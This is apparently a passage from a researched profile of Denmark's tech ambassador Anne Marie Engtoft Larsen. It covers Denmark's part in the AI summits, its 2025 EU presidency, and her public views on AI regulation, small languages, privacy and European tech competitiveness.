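The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as participants in the leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Denmark was not among them. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), again without Denmark. The Danish foreign ministry published its strategy for responsible global governance of AI the same month.

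Denmark signed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The signatories promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. Denmark had been asking technology companies for action on both. The United States and Britain did not sign.

Denmark also voted on the EU's own endorsement. The member states approved it in a written vote that ended on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations voted in favour. But the member states were approving a finished statement, so the vote doesn't show that Denmark influenced its wording.

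Denmark is one of the 87 countries that endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The others include the other 26 EU members, the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The EU endorsed it separately through Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, according to the Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

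It is unclear who, if anyone, represented Denmark at the New Delhi summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *India-Denmark Bilateral Brief* (2026) lists many Danish ministerial visits, including one in January 2026 to recruit nurses and care assistants, but none for the summit. The list is incomplete, however, and a government can endorse a declaration without sending a minister. The brief also records that Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, discussed AI with Narendra Modi at a meeting in Oslo in May 2026.

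Denmark's record looks better judged by the number of texts it signed than by their content. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, including through loss of control and misuse in biotechnology, and said that their developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. This was close to what Denmark wanted, since its 2024 strategy called for action on long-term risks and for companies to take more responsibility. The New Delhi declaration, which Denmark did endorse, is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. On security it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and it mentions neither human rights nor disinformation. A text that the United States, China and Russia could all accept was never likely to include much of the Danish programme.

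The official lists name governments, not their delegates. Denmark had no government delegation at Bletchley, and no Danish minister joined the Seoul statement. Engtoft Larsen may have attended the summits in Paris or New Delhi, but the two declarations don't show whether she did or whether she negotiated anything there.

### The EU presidency in 2025

Denmark held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from July to December 2025. In its 2024 strategy, the foreign ministry had promised to give special priority to Europe's technological leadership before and during those six months.

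The EU Council presidency gave Denmark's digital ministry more power over AI than it gave the tech ambassador. The country holding the presidency chairs most Council meetings, including those where telecommunications and digital ministers deal with AI legislation, so that role fell to Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage. Meetings of EU foreign ministers, by contrast, are chaired by the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, whichever country holds the presidency. At the UN, the EU delegation usually speaks for the member states, so the presidency did not make Denmark their negotiator in the information society review.

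Stage's ministry led the most visible digital work. In October she hosted the meeting in Jutland at which ministers from most EU countries called for stronger protection of children online. This was a long-standing Danish demand, though more about social media than AI. The main AI proposal, the European Commission's plan to postpone some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, came only on 19 November. That left Denmark about six weeks to begin the Council's discussions before Cyprus took over.

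The tech ambassador's office could contribute knowledge of the companies and contacts with other governments, but how much it contributed is unclear. Ditte Bjerregaard, as acting tech ambassador, may have done some or all of the office's work during the presidency instead of Engtoft Larsen.

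## Her public statements on AI risk and regulation

The best source for Engtoft Larsen's own views on AI is a long interview that Tech Policy Press published on 23 April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. UN agreements and summit declarations express Denmark's position, so they reveal little about what she herself thought. She gave the interview as Denmark's ambassador and argued for regulation that her government already supported, but the examples and much of the reasoning seem to be her own.

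### Slowing down generative AI

Engtoft Larsen thought it was a good time to "slow down a little bit". She said the EU could not write AI rules in days or months because 27 governments needed to go through their own processes and civil society needed a real say. She saw this slowness as part of the design. Meanwhile, a technology that people had been using to write funny speeches at Christmas was already in use at universities, newspapers and law firms.

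Engtoft Larsen wanted to slow the use of AI in sensitive areas, not stop its development. Her interviewer, Courtney Radsch, brought up Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a moratorium, but Engtoft Larsen endorsed neither. She had no problem with a company using GPT-4 to save energy in its warehouses. She was more concerned about its use in welfare benefits and the law, where a mistake can harm a particular person. Until regulation was in place, she thought governments should rule out some uses and require several rounds of checks for others. She also thought courts should not rely on an AI system's decision unless someone could explain it and a human reviewed it.

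The AI Act works in much the same way, with stricter rules for high-risk uses. But sorting AI by use does less to address dangers that come from the model itself. A model that can write malicious code can do so wherever it is used. EU negotiators later added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Engtoft Larsen noticed that the new models were getting close to a general-purpose technology, but she didn't suggest rules of that kind.

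Her call for patience seems to conflict with *Updating diplomacy*, her earlier essay for the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador. The essay is undated but describes an EU-US summit of June 2021 as recent. In it she wrote that governments "cannot wait 8, 10 or 15 years" to act on how technology will shape democracy. She also divided modern diplomacy into three waves, focused in turn on relations between states after the Congress of Vienna in 1815, international organisations after the Second World War, and now companies with political influence. The two positions are compatible if governments use diplomacy until regulation is ready. In the interview she said that perfect regulation would not arrive tomorrow, and that until it did, diplomats should ask companies for more than the law required.

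### Why she thought companies would not fix the problems themselves

Engtoft Larsen's argument was mostly about the companies' incentives, and she didn't accuse them of bad faith. She argued that people at a company on the American West Coast don't go to work thinking about what matters to a Dane, and noted that Denmark has only about six million people. She also argued that the companies lack a government's legitimacy because nobody can vote them out.

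Engtoft Larsen argued that tech companies have little commercial reason to support Danish, let alone Greenlandic, which she said had about 35,000 speakers, because they make most of their money in English, Spanish and other large languages. She was particularly worried about content moderation, since companies had many English-speaking moderators ahead of the 2024 US election but few who understood smaller languages. She said Danish democracy depended on having some moderators who knew Danish.

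She doubted that other countries would produce Danish training data, so Denmark had begun publishing its own through an online platform. She also hoped that generative AI could produce artificial data in languages where little exists. This may work for Danish but is less promising for Greenlandic, because a model has to write a language well before its output is useful for training another model.

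Radsch asked who should be paid when companies train AI on indigenous languages. Engtoft Larsen said the communities should be, but she didn't want everything to depend on a negotiation between a small group and one of five giant companies, which the small group would often lose. She preferred open-source software and digital public goods, so that communities could build their own systems and become "tech makers" instead of takers. She admitted this was a bit utopian. She didn't say who would pay for the computing power, which is a large part of why communities depend on those companies.

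She saw a similar imbalance in journalism. European countries were introducing a scheme under which platforms pay publishers for news, but she estimated that the money covered perhaps one journalist per outlet per year, too little to change the press's business model. She thought platforms should have no say over which news outlets people can see. She said Meta's decision to briefly cut off most Australian media in a payment dispute showed both how powerful the platforms were and how much they depended on the press. She wanted platforms and publishers to stop arguing over shares of revenue and recognise a common interest in reliable information.

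Her appeal to shared interests is the weakest part of her case, since it is unlikely to make companies pay for Danish journalism if they neglect Danish because it earns them little. She also partly blamed the public for preferring TikTok to well-researched articles, and conceded that no country had found the answer.

She was more hopeful about privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and public criticism of business models built on personal data had made companies more willing to discuss how much data they need. She praised Apple for treating privacy as something customers want. She asked the industry to build AI that works well with less information about its users. For instance, a digital identity could confirm to a website with an age limit that a visitor is over 18 without revealing a name, a location or a shopping history. She also wanted to keep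 end-to-end encryption and rejected the idea that security and privacy are incompatible.

Her demands of companies were fairly modest. She wanted them to collect less data, support small languages and hire moderators who know those languages. She also wanted the law to set binding limits, and didn't think this was radical. "We regulate every other industry," she said. She denied that the European approach was anti-American, and thought governments had simply been too slow.

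### The risks she stressed

In 2023 Engtoft Larsen was mainly concerned with harm to democracy and to individuals. She mentioned convincing deepfakes, disinformation, conspiracy theories, intrusive data collection and automated decisions that nobody can explain. She was also concerned about misuse by governments, citing facial recognition and other surveillance technology in authoritarian states. *Articles*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, lists two other appearances by her that year on similar themes: a BBC Radio 4 programme on the battle for liberal democracy, and DisinfoCon, a conference in Berlin.

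Engtoft Larsen wanted machines to take over work that wears out the body, but she thought replacing people in their jobs was neither necessary nor something "we want". She said that young people in the global South needed a way into the formal economy, and that in Denmark a first job is part of becoming an adult. She would also rather talk to a human about her medical records or her child's welfare. Her position is more a preference than a forecast, and she didn't explain how a government would stop employers from replacing workers if AI became cheaper.

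She does not appear to have made a public statement on humans losing control of advanced AI or on its use to build weapons. Her closest remark, in the 2023 interview, was that technology "not yet at least, does not move by itself". She was answering a question about whether regulation could keep up, and was arguing that people still decide whether a patient talks to a doctor or a chatbot.

By late 2025 she was also concerned about AI's effect on the environment. In *Tech-powered transformation*, a Danske Bank marketing article, she said AI "most likely causes a net negative impact on the environment" because of the energy data centres use. She also saw benefits, such as more efficient power grids and the Danish Meteorological Institute's use of AI to improve its forecasts. She wanted incentives for companies and consumers to use AI responsibly. She said a chatbot prompt takes about ten times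 as much energy as an ordinary search, but that figure was probably out of date. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, a little less than the 0.3 watt-hours it had given for a search in 2009.

In March 2026 she again addressed who controls the technology. CPH:DOX's *Rekindling the Machine* (2026) lists her on a panel at the Copenhagen documentary festival about AI and film, and about who should own the data, tools and infrastructure. According to the film magazine Caligari, she said that society had "outsourced our collective imagination" to a few people with similar backgrounds, and that this produces systems out of step with society's values. This differs from her 2023 argument that companies overlook small countries because they earn little there, since a company with every commercial reason to serve Denmark could still misjudge what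 Danes want.

### From rules to European technology

Engtoft Larsen's emphasis began to change in 2024. A week after the ministry presented its new strategy, she told Euronews Next that the focus would be on making Europe a "tech superpower" that could compete with American and Chinese giants. She said the EU had led on regulation, but companies overseas still shaped the tech sector. Others saw Europe as 27 markets with 27 jurisdictions, she said, and Europe would have to think across borders if it wanted its start-ups to stay. She still cared about how American companies behaved, and described tech diplomacy as a way to keep the Western industry "on the right side of history".

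Engtoft Larsen told Danske Bank that Europe had "set the rules of the road" but would not win a global race without building technology. In January 2026, she told a panel in Davos, "We're not going to regulate ourselves to success." She wanted Europe to make products good enough to buy. Thian reported in *Lessons from Europe on strengthening sovereignty through GovTech innovation* that she did not want to buy a worse product just because it was European.

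It's hard to know how much she had changed her mind. She was an official, and in 2024 she was presenting a strategy that her ministry had just adopted. The rest of the government was moving the same way. In its *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs welcomed the European Commission's focus on fewer burdens and more investment "rather than making additional rules and requirements". The EU had also passed the AI Act by then, so there was less reason to keep asking for it. She did not abandon her case for regulation. In Davos she said that rules and innovation could support each other, and she told Danske Bank that regulation should give businesses confidence as well as benefit citizens.

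Susanne Kovács's documentary *Techplomacy* premiered at CPH:DOX on 13 March 2026, less than two months after the Davos panel, but its publicity reflects her earlier positions. The Danish Film Institute's synopsis describes her pushing for regulation, accountability and digital rights in a "largely unregulated digital world", while Donald Trump's return threatens to wipe out all progress. This is the film's framing, not her own statement, and it omits her interest in European competitiveness, which by then was at least as prominent in her statements. "Largely unregulated" is an odd description of Europe in 2026, though it fits the United States better.

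### The objection that regulation costs innovation

Critics argue that European rules make Europe more dependent on the companies they are meant to restrain. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Microsoft's. The start-up then grows more slowly, moves to the United States or sells itself to an American company, and Europe has even fewer products of its own.

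Her predecessor, Klynge, raised a version of this worry in *Europe’s (AI) Dilemma*, a talk he gave after joining the business organisation Dansk Erhverv. He asked whether regulation strikes the right balance when AI may make non-European technology even more dominant. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, went further, saying in AFP's *US envoy warns EU won't win AI race 'bringing others down'* (2026) that Europe would not get into the AI economy "by bringing other people down". He was responding to EU plans to rely less on foreign suppliers of cloud services, AI and chips, so he was also defending American companies' sales.

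Engtoft Larsen agreed with part of this. She told the Davos panel that Europe could not succeed through protectionism, and that sovereignty comes from innovating in open, competitive markets. But she thought critics had misidentified the main obstacle. She said the EU's Omnibus package, which reduces compliance paperwork, would not "make or break" a European technology. In her view, the main obstacle came after a start-up's second or third large round of investment, when its owners looked for a buyer and only American companies had enough money. She wanted more European investment and a better market within Europe for selling such companies.

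She also dismissed the idea that Europe lacks a culture of science or innovation as "BS", since it exports AI talent. Thian cites a report that Europe has 30 percent more AI professionals per head than the United States. This is good evidence that Europe has the talent, but it doesn't show why people leave. They may leave for lack of capital, as she believed, or investors may be holding back partly because of the rules. American companies have to follow the same EU rules when they sell in Europe, which supports her view, because the rules alone can't explain why the buyers are American. A critic could reply that those companies first grew rich at home under looser laws, an objection her reported remarks in Davos don't address.

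The rules could even reduce the fragmentation she complained about in 2024, provided they replace 27 national sets of rules. Magnus Brunner, a European commissioner, defended EU regulation in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), which describes Europe's pitch to investors as a framework that may be stricter but is stable and consistent across member states. That advantage depends on national authorities applying the law in the same way.

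Engtoft Larsen also replied that rules have value beyond the European economy. She said ministers from the global South had urged Europe to hold its position because it was setting standards where no others existed. She is the only source for these conversations. Csernatoni (2025) raised a similar concern in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warning that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms. Like Engtoft Larsen, she called for more investment and European digital infrastructure.

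Europe's dependence on American AI became harder to ignore in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading AI company, to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*). Days earlier, a group of AI researchers had published a fictional scenario in which this happened in 2029. European regulation did not cause the order, and repealing that regulation would not have restored anyone's access. Europe would have needed comparable models of its own. This supports Engtoft Larsen's call for investment, but also shows how much her argument depends on that investment. The step she described in Davos was much smaller. Over the previous year, the Danish government had been asking American suppliers how they could guarantee it more control and security.

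She does not appear to have made any public statements on AI since leaving for Sparrow Quantum, so all her known statements on the balance between rules and innovation date from when she represented the Danish government.
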